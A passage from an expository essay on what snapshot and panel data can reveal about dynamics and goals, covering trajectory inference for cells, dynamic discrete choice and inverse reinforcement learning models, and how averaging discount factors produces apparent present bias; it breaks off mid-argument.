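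Suppose a tissue always has 100 cells in some intermediate state. Perhaps 100 cells enter it every hour and stay for one hour each, or perhaps 10 enter and stay for ten hours. The snapshot is the same. Later snapshots don't necessarily settle the matter, because a cell type whose share is falling may be dying faster, dividing less or turning into something else, as *Modeling population heterogeneity from microbial communities to immune response in cells* points out. (Users who join and leave a website cause similar trouble.)

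Rotation is harder to detect. Cells can move around a ring of states, as they do when they grow and divide, without changing how many cells are in each state. A snapshot looks the same whether they move clockwise, anticlockwise or not at all. Wagner and Klein add that snapshots lose information about whether cells can return to an earlier state, and about lasting differences between clones (families of cells descended from one ancestor).

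Getting a unique answer therefore takes several assumptions. The analyst has to know the rates at which cells enter and leave the population, and the measurements must include everything that affects what a cell does next. In *Identifying Drift, Diffusion, and Causal Structure from Temporal Snapshots*, Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2024) trace two more to Weinreb's paper: that there is no rotation, and that the analyst already knows how random the cells' movements are. Ruling out rotation excludes negative feedback loops, which are common in biology. In these loops, a gene's product eventually shuts the gene down, and the gene's activity rises and falls.

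### Rolling downhill with noise

The biologist Conrad Waddington compared a developing cell to a marble rolling down a hilly surface, whose valleys lead to the different types of mature cell. The standard mathematical version is

dX = −∇Ψ(X) dt + σ dW

Here X is the cell's state, such as the activity of each of its genes, and dX is the change in that state over a very short time dt. Ψ (psi) is the height of the landscape at each state. ∇Ψ points in the direction of steepest ascent and is larger where the slope is steeper, so the minus sign makes the cell roll downhill. dW is a random nudge with mean zero and variance dt, independent of all earlier nudges. σ (sigma) scales the nudges.

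The equation has no term for a cell's history or identity, so two cells in the same state have the same chances of moving to any other state. This strong assumption allows different cells to stand in for each other.

If the analyst knows σ, a continuous record of the population's distribution is enough to identify the slope. *Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference* (2021) gives a method that is guaranteed to recover the right trajectories as the number of snapshot times grows, even if each snapshot contains only a few cells.

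An analyst who assumes the wrong noise level, σ, can infer a slope that isn't there. *Gradient-Flow SDEs Have Unique Transient Population Dynamics* (Guan, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a flat landscape, where cells spread out at random and the variance of their positions grows by 0.2 per unit of time. An analyst who assumes that noise alone would spread them faster than this infers a valley holding them together, while one who assumes too little noise infers a hill pushing them apart. If something similar happens with people, an analyst who overestimates how random their behaviour is may credit them with a goal that none of them has.

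### Two processes with the same snapshots for ever

It would be better to learn σ from the data too, but Guan and colleagues give a simple case where this is impossible. Both landscapes below are bowls with their lowest point at zero, and both populations start with mean zero and variance 0.5.

| | Weak pull, little noise | Tenfold pull, more noise |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | dX = −X dt + dW | dX = −10X dt + √10 dW |
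| Variance of the population at every date | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between a cell's position now and one unit of time later | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

To see why the variance stays put, write the pull as −kX. The variance V then changes at the rate

dV/dt = σ² − 2kV

Noise adds σ² to the variance V per unit time, and the pull removes 2kV. These cancel at V = 0.5 both when k = 1 and σ² = 1 and when k = 10 and σ² = 10, so the two populations look identical in every snapshot. But a cell's position stops depending on where it was earlier much sooner in the second population. Multiplying the slope and σ² by the same number never changes the equilibrium, so snapshots of a population in equilibrium can at best determine the ratio between them.

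Now suppose the cells start out more widely spread. An analyst observes that the variance is falling at a rate of 3 when it equals 2, and at a rate of 1 when it equals 1. Because the population is changing, the formula now gives two equations instead of the one available at equilibrium. They are −3 = σ² − 4k and −1 = σ² − 2k, and their only solution is k = 1 and σ² = 1.

### The theorem and its proof

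Guan and colleagues prove that this holds for landscapes of almost any shape. The population's distribution over time determines both the slope and the noise if and only if that distribution changes. An analyst can check this condition directly, which is rare for an identifying assumption.

The proof uses the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the distribution p of the whole population changes:

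∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇Ψ) + (σ²/2)Δp

The first term on the right is the effect of cells rolling downhill, and the second is the effect of noise, which spreads them from crowded states to emptier ones. Suppose two models, with landscapes Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ and noise σ₁² and σ₂², produce the same p at every moment. The left-hand sides are then equal, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

0 = ∇·(p∇(Ψ₁ − Ψ₂)) + ((σ₁² − σ₂²)/2)Δp

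If the two noise levels are equal, the earlier result for known noise already implies that the slopes are the same. So let σ₁² be the larger. The equation now has the form of a Fokker–Planck equation for an imaginary third population, with landscape Ψ₁ − Ψ₂ and noise σ₁² − σ₂², and the zero on the left means that this population is in equilibrium. Under the theorem's conditions there is at most one distribution for which that is true. The real population must have this distribution at every moment, so it never changes. (For the two bowls, the imaginary population has a pull of 9 and noise of 9, and its equilibrium variance is again 0.5.)

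The theorem requires a landscape that stays fixed over time, noise of the same strength in every state and direction, and slopes that don't change too abruptly or grow too fast. It also requires that no cells enter or leave the population and that the analyst observe the exact distribution continuously, which nobody can do.

A corollary partly removes this last requirement. Three snapshots are enough, with probability 1, under these conditions:

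- The true model belongs to a countable set of candidates, such as all the models that a computer can store.
- All the candidates have smooth landscapes and start from the same distribution.
- The measurement times are random draws, one from each of three successive intervals.
- The three distributions all differ from one another.

In the argument for three snapshots, two candidates with a real chance of agreeing at randomly chosen times would have to agree at infinitely many moments in each interval. Those moments must cluster around some point, where the two distributions are also changing at the same rate, so the subtraction argument applies there. Applying it in the first two intervals gives the same distribution at two different times. But a population moving downhill with noise keeps losing a quantity called free energy until it reaches equilibrium, so it can't return to an earlier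 distribution. Both candidates must therefore have reached equilibrium by then, which would make the second and third snapshots identical, and the last condition rules that out.

The result still assumes that each snapshot shows the exact distribution, so it doesn't imply that three samples of a few thousand cells are enough. Guan and colleagues also built an algorithm that estimates the paths, slope and noise in turn, repeating until the estimates settle. On simulated data and data from human embryonic stem cells, it did markedly better than earlier methods of the same type, which fix the noise in advance.

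### Hidden circulation

All of this depends on there being no rotation. Nguyen and Malysheva (2026), in *Beyond Gradient Flow*, study what happens without that assumption. They split the systematic part of the motion, F, into two pieces:

F = −∇Φ + h, where ∇·(ρh) = 0

The first piece is downhill motion on a landscape Φ. The second, h, is circulation. The condition on h means that it carries as many cells into every small region as out of it, so the population's distribution ρ stays the same. For example, stirring a perfectly round cloud of cells moves the cells but leaves the cloud unchanged. *Trajectory Inference via Mean-field Langevin in Path Space* (2022) calls recovering this part of the motion "hopeless" and assumes a landscape instead.

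If the law of motion can change over time, snapshots alone cannot show whether cells are rotating. Nguyen and Malysheva show that any smoothly changing population can be explained without circulation, however strongly the real cells rotate. Many methods favour the least movement that fits the data, so they arrive at that explanation. In one test with a known rotation, such a method matched the snapshots to the limit of the computer's precision but missed the rotation entirely at every sample size.

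Requiring a single law that stays the same over time helps, because circulation that is invisible in one snapshot may be visible in another. Rotating a round cloud changes nothing, but if the cloud later stretches into an oval, the same rotation will turn the oval. For bell-shaped populations, Nguyen and Malysheva calculate that if a cell's state has m dimensions, m snapshots of generally different shapes are necessary and sufficient to expose every circulation that a polynomial can describe. For this to work, the analyst must also know how fast the distribution is changing at each of those times. For linear laws, Guan and colleagues (2024) show that continuous observation identifies the motion and the noise together, rotation included, in almost every case.

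Real snapshots don't include rates of change, which creates another gap. Nguyen and Malysheva's example is a cloud that shrinks towards the centre as it turns at a constant speed ω. An elongated cloud looks the same after half a turn. Suppose it turns by 10 degrees between hourly snapshots. A cloud turning by 190 degrees an hour would produce the same snapshots, as would one turning by 170 degrees an hour in the opposite direction. In general, adding π/Δ to ω, where Δ is the time between snapshots, leaves the snapshots unchanged. This is aliasing, which also makes wagon wheels in films appear to turn backwards. Taking more snapshots on the hour won't help, but one on the half-hour would, since the cloud would have turned by 5 degrees in the first case and 95 in the second.

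Assuming a landscape when there isn't one can make predictions much worse. *Simulation-Free Learning of Population Dynamics with Wasserstein Lagrangian Residuals* (2026) compares a landscape method with one that allows momentum and so can represent oscillation. Both learned from the same three snapshots and predicted the population at two other times. When the population moved downhill, their errors were about equal, at 0.27 and 0.29. When it oscillated, the landscape method's error was 1.32 and the momentum method's was 0.39. These figures come from a single run, but the landscape method should be expected to do worse on oscillation because a landscape of this kind can't produce a population that repeats itself.

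Outside knowledge can sometimes make up for not observing change over time. *Identifiability of a linear dynamical reaction-diffusion system with directed interactions* (2026) cites a result for linear models in which no two variables act directly on each other in both directions. In these models, even one snapshot of a population in equilibrium can determine how the variables interact. Biologists may know enough about a set of genes to rule out such two-way effects, but this seems harder to do for human motives.

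### Checking the inferences with DNA barcodes

Biologists can link their snapshots by inserting a random stretch of DNA, called a barcode, into each cell's genome, often with a virus. The cell's descendants inherit the barcode. In many newer methods the cell also copies it into RNA, so one round of sequencing shows both a cell's family and its state.

The design closest to a panel is clonal resampling, a term used by Wagner and Klein. Researchers let each marked cell divide, sequence some of its descendants early, and let the others develop before sequencing them too. They never measure the same cell twice, but sister cells start out alike, so the one sequenced early indicates what the other was like at that time.

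Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues (2020), in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, traced the lineages of blood-forming cells from mice and used the results to test methods that work from snapshots alone. The methods did well on the overall direction, as cells moved steadily along the sequence of stages inferred from the snapshots. They did worse on individual fates, because cells were committed to a type earlier than the best algorithms could detect. Separated sister cells also became the same type more often than their gene activity could explain, so something that RNA sequencing doesn't measure was already influencing them.

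This violates the assumption that two cells in the same measured state have the same prospects. Wagner and Klein describe how two kinds of cell, already committed to different fates, could look alike for a time and then diverge. A snapshot method would find a single path that forks and wrongly infer that the cells' fates are decided at the fork. Cells with different origins can also come to look alike. In zebrafish embryos, barcodes showed that similar-looking cells in the pharyngeal arches, which help form the jaw and gills, came from two different tissues.

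One way to look for the missing information is to measure more about each cell. *Single-cell lineage capture across genomic modalities with CellTag-multi* describes barcodes that work alongside measurements of both gene activity and which stretches of DNA are open for use. Linked records can also help researchers choose experiments. Wagner and Klein report that Brent Biddy and colleagues used barcodes to follow skin-type cells as they were converted into another type. Families of cells that later converted successfully had a distinctive early pattern of gene activity. When the researchers added one of the genes in that pattern, *Mettl7a1*, to the procedure, more cells converted, which is much stronger evidence that the gene aids conversion than a resemblance between snapshots would be.

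Sequencing can miss barcodes, unrelated cells sometimes get the same one, and researchers learn nothing from a family unless they capture at least two of its members.

### From cells to students

Cells don't have aims, and Ψ summarizes chemical influences, so any comparison with human goals is only an analogy. But the statistical problem is similar enough that *Learning Population-Level Diffusions with Generative RNNs* (2016), an early paper on recovering motion from snapshots, compares cells with people in health surveys, where much of the data on ageing and disability is also cross-sectional.

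The two student populations from the previous section, the daily coin-tossers and those with a 10% chance of switching each day, show what the positive result would mean for people. Both were in equilibrium, with half the students studying, so they looked the same in every snapshot, like the cells in the two bowls.

Suppose instead that 90% are studying on the first day of term. In the coin-tossing population, the share falls to 50% on the second day and stays there. In the other, it falls to 82% and then to 75.6%. If a is the chance that a resting student starts and b is the chance that a studying student stops, then

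share tomorrow = a + (1 − a − b) × share today

Three snapshots that show a change give two equations, which determine a and b. They also give the joint distribution of behaviour on successive days, which repeated cross-sections normally do not determine. Snapshots of 90% and 82% alone are consistent with anywhere from 8% to 18% of students having stopped. Under the common law, 9% stopped and 1% started.

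The answer depends on the assumption that a and b are the same for everyone. Suppose that 10% of students always study, 10% never do, and the remaining 80% all study on the first day and then have a 10% chance of switching each day. The snapshots are again 90%, 82% and 75.6%, and they match the common law on every later day too. But now only 8% of students stopped on the second day, nobody started, and a fifth will never change. An analyst who assumed one law for everyone would get a perfect fit and wrongly predict that every student will eventually have both days when they study and days when they don't. Lasting differences between people, like the hidden differences between sister cells, may not show up in the snapshots at all.

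Even where everyone follows the same law, recovering that law doesn't show what any one person did. It gives a student who was studying on Monday a 10% chance of having stopped on Tuesday, but doesn't show whether she stopped. Similarly, a landscape with a fork might give each cell an even chance of entering either valley without showing which one a particular cell took. If the law is in doubt, these probabilities are too. Guan, Atanackovic and Neklyudov (2026) note in *A Call to Lagrangian Action* that different sets of individual paths can produce the same changes in a population.

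Ψ describes where things tend to go, for whatever reason, so the low point of a landscape doesn't have to be anybody's goal either. A landscape fitted to household finances might well have a valley at heavy debt, because interest accumulates and wages are low, even though almost nobody there would have been trying to get into debt.

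## Career and replacement choices: what following the same people adds

A landscape fitted to household finances can have a valley at heavy debt because the method does not separate what people seek from what happens to them. Economists try to separate the two by assuming that people make choices with the future in mind. They usually use dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person picks one of a few actions at each date, weighing what each action gives now against the situations it is likely to lead to. They mostly fit these models to panels, which follow the same people over time and so show what situations follow from each choice and what the same person does next.

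### Harold Zurcher's buses

The standard example is the economist John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month the maintenance superintendent, Harold Zurcher, decided for each bus whether to replace the engine or keep it. Replacing an engine was expensive, but an old one cost more to run and might break down. Rust used about ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to estimate the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions sensible.

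If Zurcher always did what the mileage called for, he would treat two buses with the same mileage alike, and he didn't. Rust therefore assumed that each option also carries a random extra payoff each month, which Zurcher knew about and the analyst does not. Perhaps a mechanic was ill or a repair bay was free. If these extras are independent and follow a particular distribution (the Gumbel), the chance of choosing action a in situation s takes the logit form:

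P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / [sum of exp Q(s, ·) over all the actions]

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × expected V(next situation)

Here r is the reward, β is the discount factor, and V is the value of being in a situation and choosing well from then on. V(s) equals the logarithm of the sum in square brackets. The spread of the random extras sets the unit for all these quantities.

Rust's panel follows buses, but the goals in it are those of one man, Zurcher. Pooling the buses was reasonable, provided they are alike, because each bus adds more of his decisions.

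### Liking the work or wanting the result

For two actions, such as studying and resting, the logit formula reduces to

log [P(study) / P(rest)] = [r(study) − r(rest)] + β × [V(after studying) − V(after resting)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds of studying, which an analyst can observe. The right-hand side is a difference in present reward plus a discounted difference in future value, and the data determine only their sum.

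Suppose a student studies on 73% of evenings, a log-odds of 1. She may enjoy studying 1 unit more than resting and not care about the future. Or she may enjoy it 2 units less than resting but expect a future gain that is worth 3 units to her now. Both explanations predict that she studies equally often as long as her circumstances stay the same.

Suppose the school cancels the exam. If she likes studying, the log-odds stay at 1. If she was studying for the exam, the future gain disappears and the log-odds fall to −2, so she studies on only 12% of evenings. A fall to −0.5 would mean that the exam contributed 1.5 and that she dislikes studying by 0.5. These conclusions assume that cancelling the exam doesn't change how pleasant studying is and that the exam was her only future reason to study. If she also wanted the knowledge for a later job, the analyst would mistake that remaining reason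 for enjoyment.

Without a change of this kind, any record of behaviour is consistent with a person who has no long-term goals. Rawat and Rust point out that we can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. For the student, that is −0.31 for studying and −1.31 for resting. If we do this in every situation, V is zero everywhere, because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The future then makes no difference to any choice.

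Economists usually get a unique answer by fixing one action's reward in advance. A situation with two actions has two unknown rewards but only one log-odds, so one number per situation is undetermined. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, calls the action whose reward the analyst fixes the "anchor action", and gives engine replacement as the anchor for Rust's buses. If the analyst also knows β and how each action changes the situation, the logit formula determines all the other rewards.

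Kang calls this a normalization, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and for long-term goals they have the better case. The student in the opening example dislikes studying but wants to pass, and passing pleases her the next day, whatever she does then. If an analyst sets the reward for resting to zero in every situation, including the day after a pass, the model no longer includes that pleasure. The analyst can then explain her studying only by assuming that she enjoys it, like the other student in that example, and the resulting model fits perfectly but omits her goal.

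The anchor does less harm when its payoff is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Peter Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid instalments. A reader who gives up a series gets nothing more from it, so it is plausible to set the reward for leaving at zero. This let the researchers separate enjoyment of the current chapter from the wish to find out what happens next.

### Separating patience from the size of the prize

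Cancelling the exam showed that the future gain was worth 3 to the student that evening, but not how patient she is, because different combinations of prize and patience give the same value. A prize of 3.33 with a discount factor of 0.9 is worth 3, and so is a prize of 6 with a discount factor of 0.5.

Rust met this problem with the buses. He could not estimate β precisely, so he fixed it at 0.9999 a month, although 0.98 fitted about as well. A cost one year away keeps 99.9% of its weight at 0.9999 and 78% at 0.98. A model in which Zurcher ignored the future fitted worse, but this result depended on Rust's simple assumption about how running costs rise with mileage. If Rust had let the cost at each mileage take any value, the logarithm trick would have made that model fit perfectly.

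Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed the general result in 2002 that choices determine the rewards only once the analyst has fixed the distribution of the random extras, the discount factor and the rewards of one reference action. They also showed that an exclusion restriction could replace the assumed discount factor. This is a variable, such as the cancelled exam, that changes an action's future value but not its present reward.

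Suppose that students are applying for one of two courses, medicine or design. Those who study tonight get an offer, which they can later accept or decline, and those who rest get none. Of the students with an offer, 95% accept in medicine and 50% in design. If declining is worth zero, the logit formula makes the value of holding an offer equal to minus the logarithm of the share who decline:

- Medicine: −log 0.05 = 3.00
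- Design: −log 0.50 = 0.69

Now suppose that two-thirds of the medicine applicants study tonight and one-fifth of the design applicants do. Their log-odds of studying are 0.69 and −1.39. If both groups dislike studying equally, that dislike cancels when we subtract one from the other:

0.69 − (−1.39) = β × (3.00 − 0.69)

This gives β = 0.90 and a dislike of studying of about 2. But the same figures fit students who ignore the future, if medicine applicants enjoy studying (0.69) and design applicants dislike it (1.39). The estimate of patience therefore depends on the assumption that both groups feel the same about studying tonight.

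This example has only one future decision, so the equation has one solution. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that the equation can have several solutions over a longer future. An exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite list of values, which may still include both a patient and an impatient one. Rawat and Rust also cite work by Yao and colleagues in which experts with different planning horizons reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. All of this assumes one discount factor for the whole group, and averaging people with different discount factors creates a further problem.

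Selection is also a problem, because only students who studied received an offer, and they may be the ones who wanted it most. Their acceptance rate would then overstate what an offer is worth to the students who rested. Separate surveys of who studied and who accepted are enough for the calculation only if all the applicants to a course are alike. Otherwise, the analyst has to follow the same students through both decisions.

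### Eleven years of young men's choices

*The Career Decisions of Young Men* (Wolpin and Keane, 1995) applied a model of this kind to people. Economists usually cite the 1997 published version, as Keane and Wolpin. The study uses 11 years of observations from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, an American panel that began in 1979. The sample in the published version is 1,373 white men, whose records begin at age 16.

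Each year a man in the model attends school, works in a white-collar or blue-collar job, serves in the military or stays at home. Schooling and work experience raise his later wages, so staying in school can make sense even if he could earn more now by leaving. In his lecture slides on the study, *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, Heckman (2021) describes it as basic investment theory combined with a generalized Roy model, in which people with different skills sort themselves into different kinds of work. The survey also recorded wages, so the researchers could measure part of the reward directly.

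The researchers used the men's choices and wages to infer four types, which the survey did not record. Each type has its own starting skills in each occupation and its own taste for school and for staying at home. In the 1997 version, differences between types already present at age 16 accounted for 90% of the variation in lifetime utility, the total discounted reward over a man's life, and everything that happened to the men afterwards accounted for the rest.

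The types mix aims with abilities, so this result doesn't show that people's aims are settled by 16. A man who leaves school early may want a professional career as much as anyone but have little chance of getting one. The 90% is also partly due to how the model represents luck. Its random shocks are independent from year to year, so good and bad years largely cancel over a lifetime. If a man found a vocation at 19 and kept it, the model would have no lasting shock to represent the change, so the vocation would tend to be counted as part of the type he had at 16.

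The model also assumes that each man knows his own type from the start. Bunting, Diegert and Maurel (2024), in *Heterogeneity, Uncertainty and Learning*, separate the traits that people know they have from those they discover later. The distinction matters for inferring goals because a student who drops out of medicine may have stopped wanting to be a doctor or may have learned that she is bad at chemistry. They show that a short panel can reveal how both kinds of trait are distributed, if the undiscovered traits and temporary luck follow normal distributions. Their method needs outcomes, such as grades or wages, as well as choices.

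### Habit or lasting difference

Heckman used urns to ask whether people repeat their choices because they differ from one another or because past choices affect later ones. A small example shows how much each extra observation helps.

In one population, half the students have a 90% chance of studying on any day, the other half have a 10% chance, and nobody forms habits. In another, all the students are alike. Each tosses a coin to decide whether to study on the first day, then repeats the previous day's choice with probability 0.82. Over two days, the two populations look the same: 41% study on both days, 41% on neither, 9% on the first only and 9% on the second only. Their patterns of study differ once a third day is included.

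| Three-day record | Lasting differences | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Study, study, study | 36.5% | 33.6% |
| Study, study, rest | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| Study, rest, study | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Rest, study, study | 4.5% | 7.4% |

The other four records mirror these. If people have lasting differences but no habits, how common a record is depends only on its number of study days, so the three records with two study days are equally common. Habit makes the one that switches back and forth rarer than the other two.

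Real populations have both features, and records usually start in the middle of people's lives. A student who is studying on the first recorded day may be doing so because of her tastes or because of a habit she formed earlier. Economists call this the initial conditions problem. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo, 2018) describes two ways to deal with it. A random-effects model, such as Wolpin and Keane's model with four types, assumes a form for the differences between people and for how they relate to the first observation. A fixed-effects method places no restrictions on those differences and relies on comparisons in which they cancel.

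In *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity*, Aguirregabiria (2022) cites work by Simonov and colleagues on shoppers' loyalty to brands. They found that when common random-effects models were wrong about the starting point, their estimates could be off by more than twice the true size of the effect, even with three or four years of data on each household's shopping.

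### Four purchases

Aguirregabiria shows how to cancel the differences between shoppers if the data include at least four purchases per household. Take two histories, with prices constant throughout:

- A: tea, coffee, tea, coffee
- B: tea, tea, coffee, coffee

A and B start and end with the same brand and contain the same number of purchases of each brand, but A has three switches and B has one. In the logit model, the probability of each purchase after the first is a fraction whose numerator depends on the household's taste for the brand it buys, the future value of having bought that brand, and the cost of any switch. The denominator depends on the brand the household bought last time.

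After the first purchase, each history contains two purchases of coffee and one of tea, so the tastes and future values are the same in both. In each history, the household has also come from tea twice and from coffee once, so the denominators match too. When we divide one probability by the other, all that remains is the cost of the two extra switches:

log P(A) − log P(B) = −[cost of tea to coffee + cost of coffee to tea]

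If 135 households follow history A for every 1,000 that follow B, the two costs add up to 2. This relation holds for every household, whatever its tastes, and so for any mixture of households. Three purchases would not be enough, because any two three-purchase histories with the same start, end and totals are identical.

The method works however far ahead people look. Aguirregabiria and colleagues let the discount factor differ from person to person, and the analyst never has to estimate it. But when behaviour also depends on how long ago someone last changed their choice, the method can recover some quantities only for people who ignore the future.

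Aguirregabiria identifies the effect of price with an exclusion restriction that works the opposite way from the cancelled exam. A one-week sale on laundry detergent makes buying more attractive now. If sales come at random, this week's sale doesn't predict next month's prices, so the future value of having bought a given brand stays the same. The response to the sale then shows how much shoppers care about the current price.

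This method succeeds with short records, but it recovers only a switching cost that everyone shares. It cancels out the tastes and plans that distinguish one household from another. Even estimating the shared cost requires assuming that similar households find switching equally hard. Kong, Dubé and Daljord, whose work Aguirregabiria discusses, let switching costs vary freely between consumers and found that ordinary panel data then give only a range for the effect of past purchases.

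### How many types are there?

To estimate the distribution of aims, an analyst has to recover the differences between people instead of cancelling them out. If each person has a fixed chance of studying each day, one day of data gives the average of those chances. Following the same people for a second day adds the average of the squared chances, a third day adds the average of the cubed chances, and so on. Each further day narrows the set of possible distributions, but many may remain.

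In the population with lasting differences, half the students study with probability 0.9 each day and half with probability 0.1. In another population, 32% always study, 32% never do and 36% toss a coin every day. Each of the eight possible three-day records is as common in one population as in the other, so an analyst with any number of three-day records could not tell whether 36% of the students were tossing a coin. Four-day records could distinguish the populations, because 32.8% of the first and 34.3% of the second study on all four days.

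In 2009, Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu worked out the conditions under which a short panel can identify a limited number of types. In their simplest case, with two possible actions, three periods are enough to recover two types if the analyst knows there are no more than two. For each further type, the recorded circumstances must take one more value, and the types must respond to them differently enough. If wages rise, for example, one type of student might leave school while another stays, which helps the analyst tell them apart. When past choices also affect present ones, the conditions require at least six periods.

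Bunting (2023), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, describes two weaknesses in this result. An analyst cannot tell from the data whether the types respond differently enough, and can generally learn only a minimum number of types. Bunting proves that the types do respond differently enough in one broad class of models. If the number of types is finite, the analyst can then learn it from the data. The method also works when abilities or tastes vary continuously from person to person. These results require that some circumstance that matters to the choice varies continuously, that the random extras have the Gumbel distribution, and that the analyst already knows the discount factor.

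Applied work often uses as few as two or three types, according to Aguirregabiria. Wolpin and Keane use four types for 1,373 men, so on average about 340 men share each set of starting skills and tastes. Each type is also a composite agent, although it combines fewer people than a single model of everyone would.

### From types to one person

Even an analyst who knows the types and their shares exactly may not know which type a given person is. The probability comes from Bayes' rule:

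P(type | record) ∝ share of the population in that type × P(record | type)

With the 90% and 10% students, a single day of study makes it 90% likely that the student is of the first type, and three in a row make it 99.9% likely. One day of study and one of rest leave the chances at fifty-fifty.

Identifying a student's type takes much longer when the types are more alike. Suppose there are equal numbers of two types, one that studies on 60% of days and one that studies on 40%. Each day of study multiplies the odds that a student is of the first type by 1.5, and each day of rest divides them by 1.5. After six days of study and four of rest, the probability that she is of the first type is 69%. It reaches 95% when she has studied on eight more days than she has rested, which takes a student of the first type about 40 days on average. Adding more students to the data doesn't shorten this. With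 a shorter record, a prediction for her stays close to the population average.

A long record may not help either if two types of people behave alike throughout it. One medical student may want to be a surgeon and another to satisfy her parents. They could attend the same lectures for six years and differ only when they choose a specialty, or when the parents die. An 11-year panel is long by the standards of the field, but Wolpin and Keane followed their men only into their twenties. Their data could reveal what the men wanted for their forties only if it affected what they did before 30.

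### The same model in machine learning

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) leads to the same equations from a different assumption. The agent earns a bonus for varying its choices, instead of receiving payoffs hidden from the analyst, and this makes it choose at random in the proportions given by the logit formula. Kang proves that the two models are equivalent under standard settings, so they can't be distinguished using any record of situations and actions. But they explain the same behavior differently. If a student rests one evening, an economist assumes she had a reason the analyst couldn't see, whereas in the IRL version variety is part of what she values.

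Rawat and Rust conclude that economists and IRL researchers can learn from each other. Economists have worked longer on what the data can identify, while IRL researchers have found ways to handle much larger problems, up to the scale of Google Maps routes. Some newer methods are "model-free", meaning they learn from recorded changes of situation without estimating the probability of each change. They still assume that people's expectations are correct on average. Larger data sets and neural networks do not resolve the ambiguity between present reward and future value.

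### Are people this rational?

The strongest doubts about these models concern their assumption that people know the odds, plan ahead and choose the best option. If people make mistakes, the model's estimates may count those mistakes as preferences, as happened with Alice, whose procrastination looked like indifference to her task. Rawat and Rust accept much of this criticism. They note that humans can't be perfect optimizers, since the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, and that there is little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly.

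Sometimes the goal is known but the beliefs are in doubt. Axel Anderson and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust discuss, studied where professional tennis players aim their serves. The researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win, and concluded that the players served less well than they could have because they misjudged their chances. If the researchers had assumed that the players' beliefs were correct, they would have had to explain the players' choices by inventing a preference for certain serves. With most long-term goals, both the beliefs and the aims are unknown, and choices alone don't show which of them explains an odd decision.

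The results can also depend on the exact form of the reward function. In the 1997 career study, a basic version of the model gave a discount factor of about 0.79 a year. A fuller version, which included factors such as the cost of returning to school, fitted much better and gave about 0.94. A reward ten years away has 9% of its full weight at the first rate and 52% at the second. Both versions were fitted to the same men's choices, but the basic one implies that the men were far more short-sighted.

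The best evidence for these models comes from field experiments. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin studied a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. They fitted a model of parents' choices using only families who had not been offered the money, then predicted the payments' effect. A model that merely described these families' past behaviour would have had no data on payments to base a prediction on. Rawat and Rust report that the predictions were accurate, and that Lee and colleagues had similar success with readers of serial fiction.

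This is impressive, but it tests some parts of a model more than others. Rawat and Rust note that certain predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. These include the response to a payment for doing something, if the payment's size is known in the model's units. For example, the model predicts the same response to an offer of money for an evening's work from the student who wants to pass and the one who enjoys studying. But if both are guaranteed a pass, only the student who wants to pass stops studying.

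## Patience: how averaging steady planners produces an inconsistent one

Economists who fit models of career choice or engine replacement usually give everyone in the data the same discount factor. But people differ in patience, and averaging a patient person with an impatient one produces a composite agent that makes plans and then drops them, which neither person does.

### Two steady people and their average

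Exponential discounting, the standard assumption, gives a reward t periods away the weight δᵗ, where δ is the discount factor. Suppose an analyst averages the weights of two people, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5.

| Periods until the reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient person | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.349 | 0.314 |
| Impatient person | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
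| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.175 | 0.157 |

The composite agent has the weights in the last row. Offered 10 now or 14 one period later, it values the later reward at 14 × 0.70 = 9.8 and takes the 10. Offered 10 at period ten or 14 at period eleven, it values them at 1.75 and 2.20 and prefers to wait. Economists call this pattern present bias. If the composite still has the same weights when period ten arrives, it takes the 10. Its preferences are time-inconsistent because it abandons its plan without learning anything new.

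Neither person ever reverses their choice. The patient one always waits, since 14 × 0.9 = 12.6 is more than 10, and the impatient one never does, since 14 × 0.5 = 7 is less than 10. The composite reverses because the impatient person has little influence on how it values distant dates. By period ten, the patient person supplies 99.7% of the combined weight. The composite therefore compromises between the two people when valuing tomorrow, but compares distant dates with each other almost as the patient person does.

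Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a popular formula for present-biased individuals, uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, where a β below 1 reduces the value of everything that is not immediate. At long delays the average in the table approaches 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ, where 0.5 is the share of patient people in the sample. An analyst who compared the present with distant dates would mistake that share for β and report β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, which describes someone who halves the value of anything she has to wait for.

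The reversal in this example appears when the analyst averages valuations but disappears when the analyst counts choices, because half the people choose to wait at both dates. *Theory as data compression* (2026) uses valuations. It fits discounting models to an experiment in which each subject gave six of them, for delays from three months to four years. The models predict one weight per delay for everybody and treat the differences between subjects as error. Such a model fits best when it matches the mean at each delay, so a sample of perfectly steady people would look present-biased.

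### What Jackson and Yariv proved

Jackson and Yariv (2011) showed in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that the example is typical. They assume that everyone discounts exponentially, receives the same stream of consumption, and gets the same utility from a given amount in a given period. If at least two people with different discount factors have positive weight, any weighted sum of their utilities is present-biased.

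To see why, consider how the composite discounts between one period and the next:

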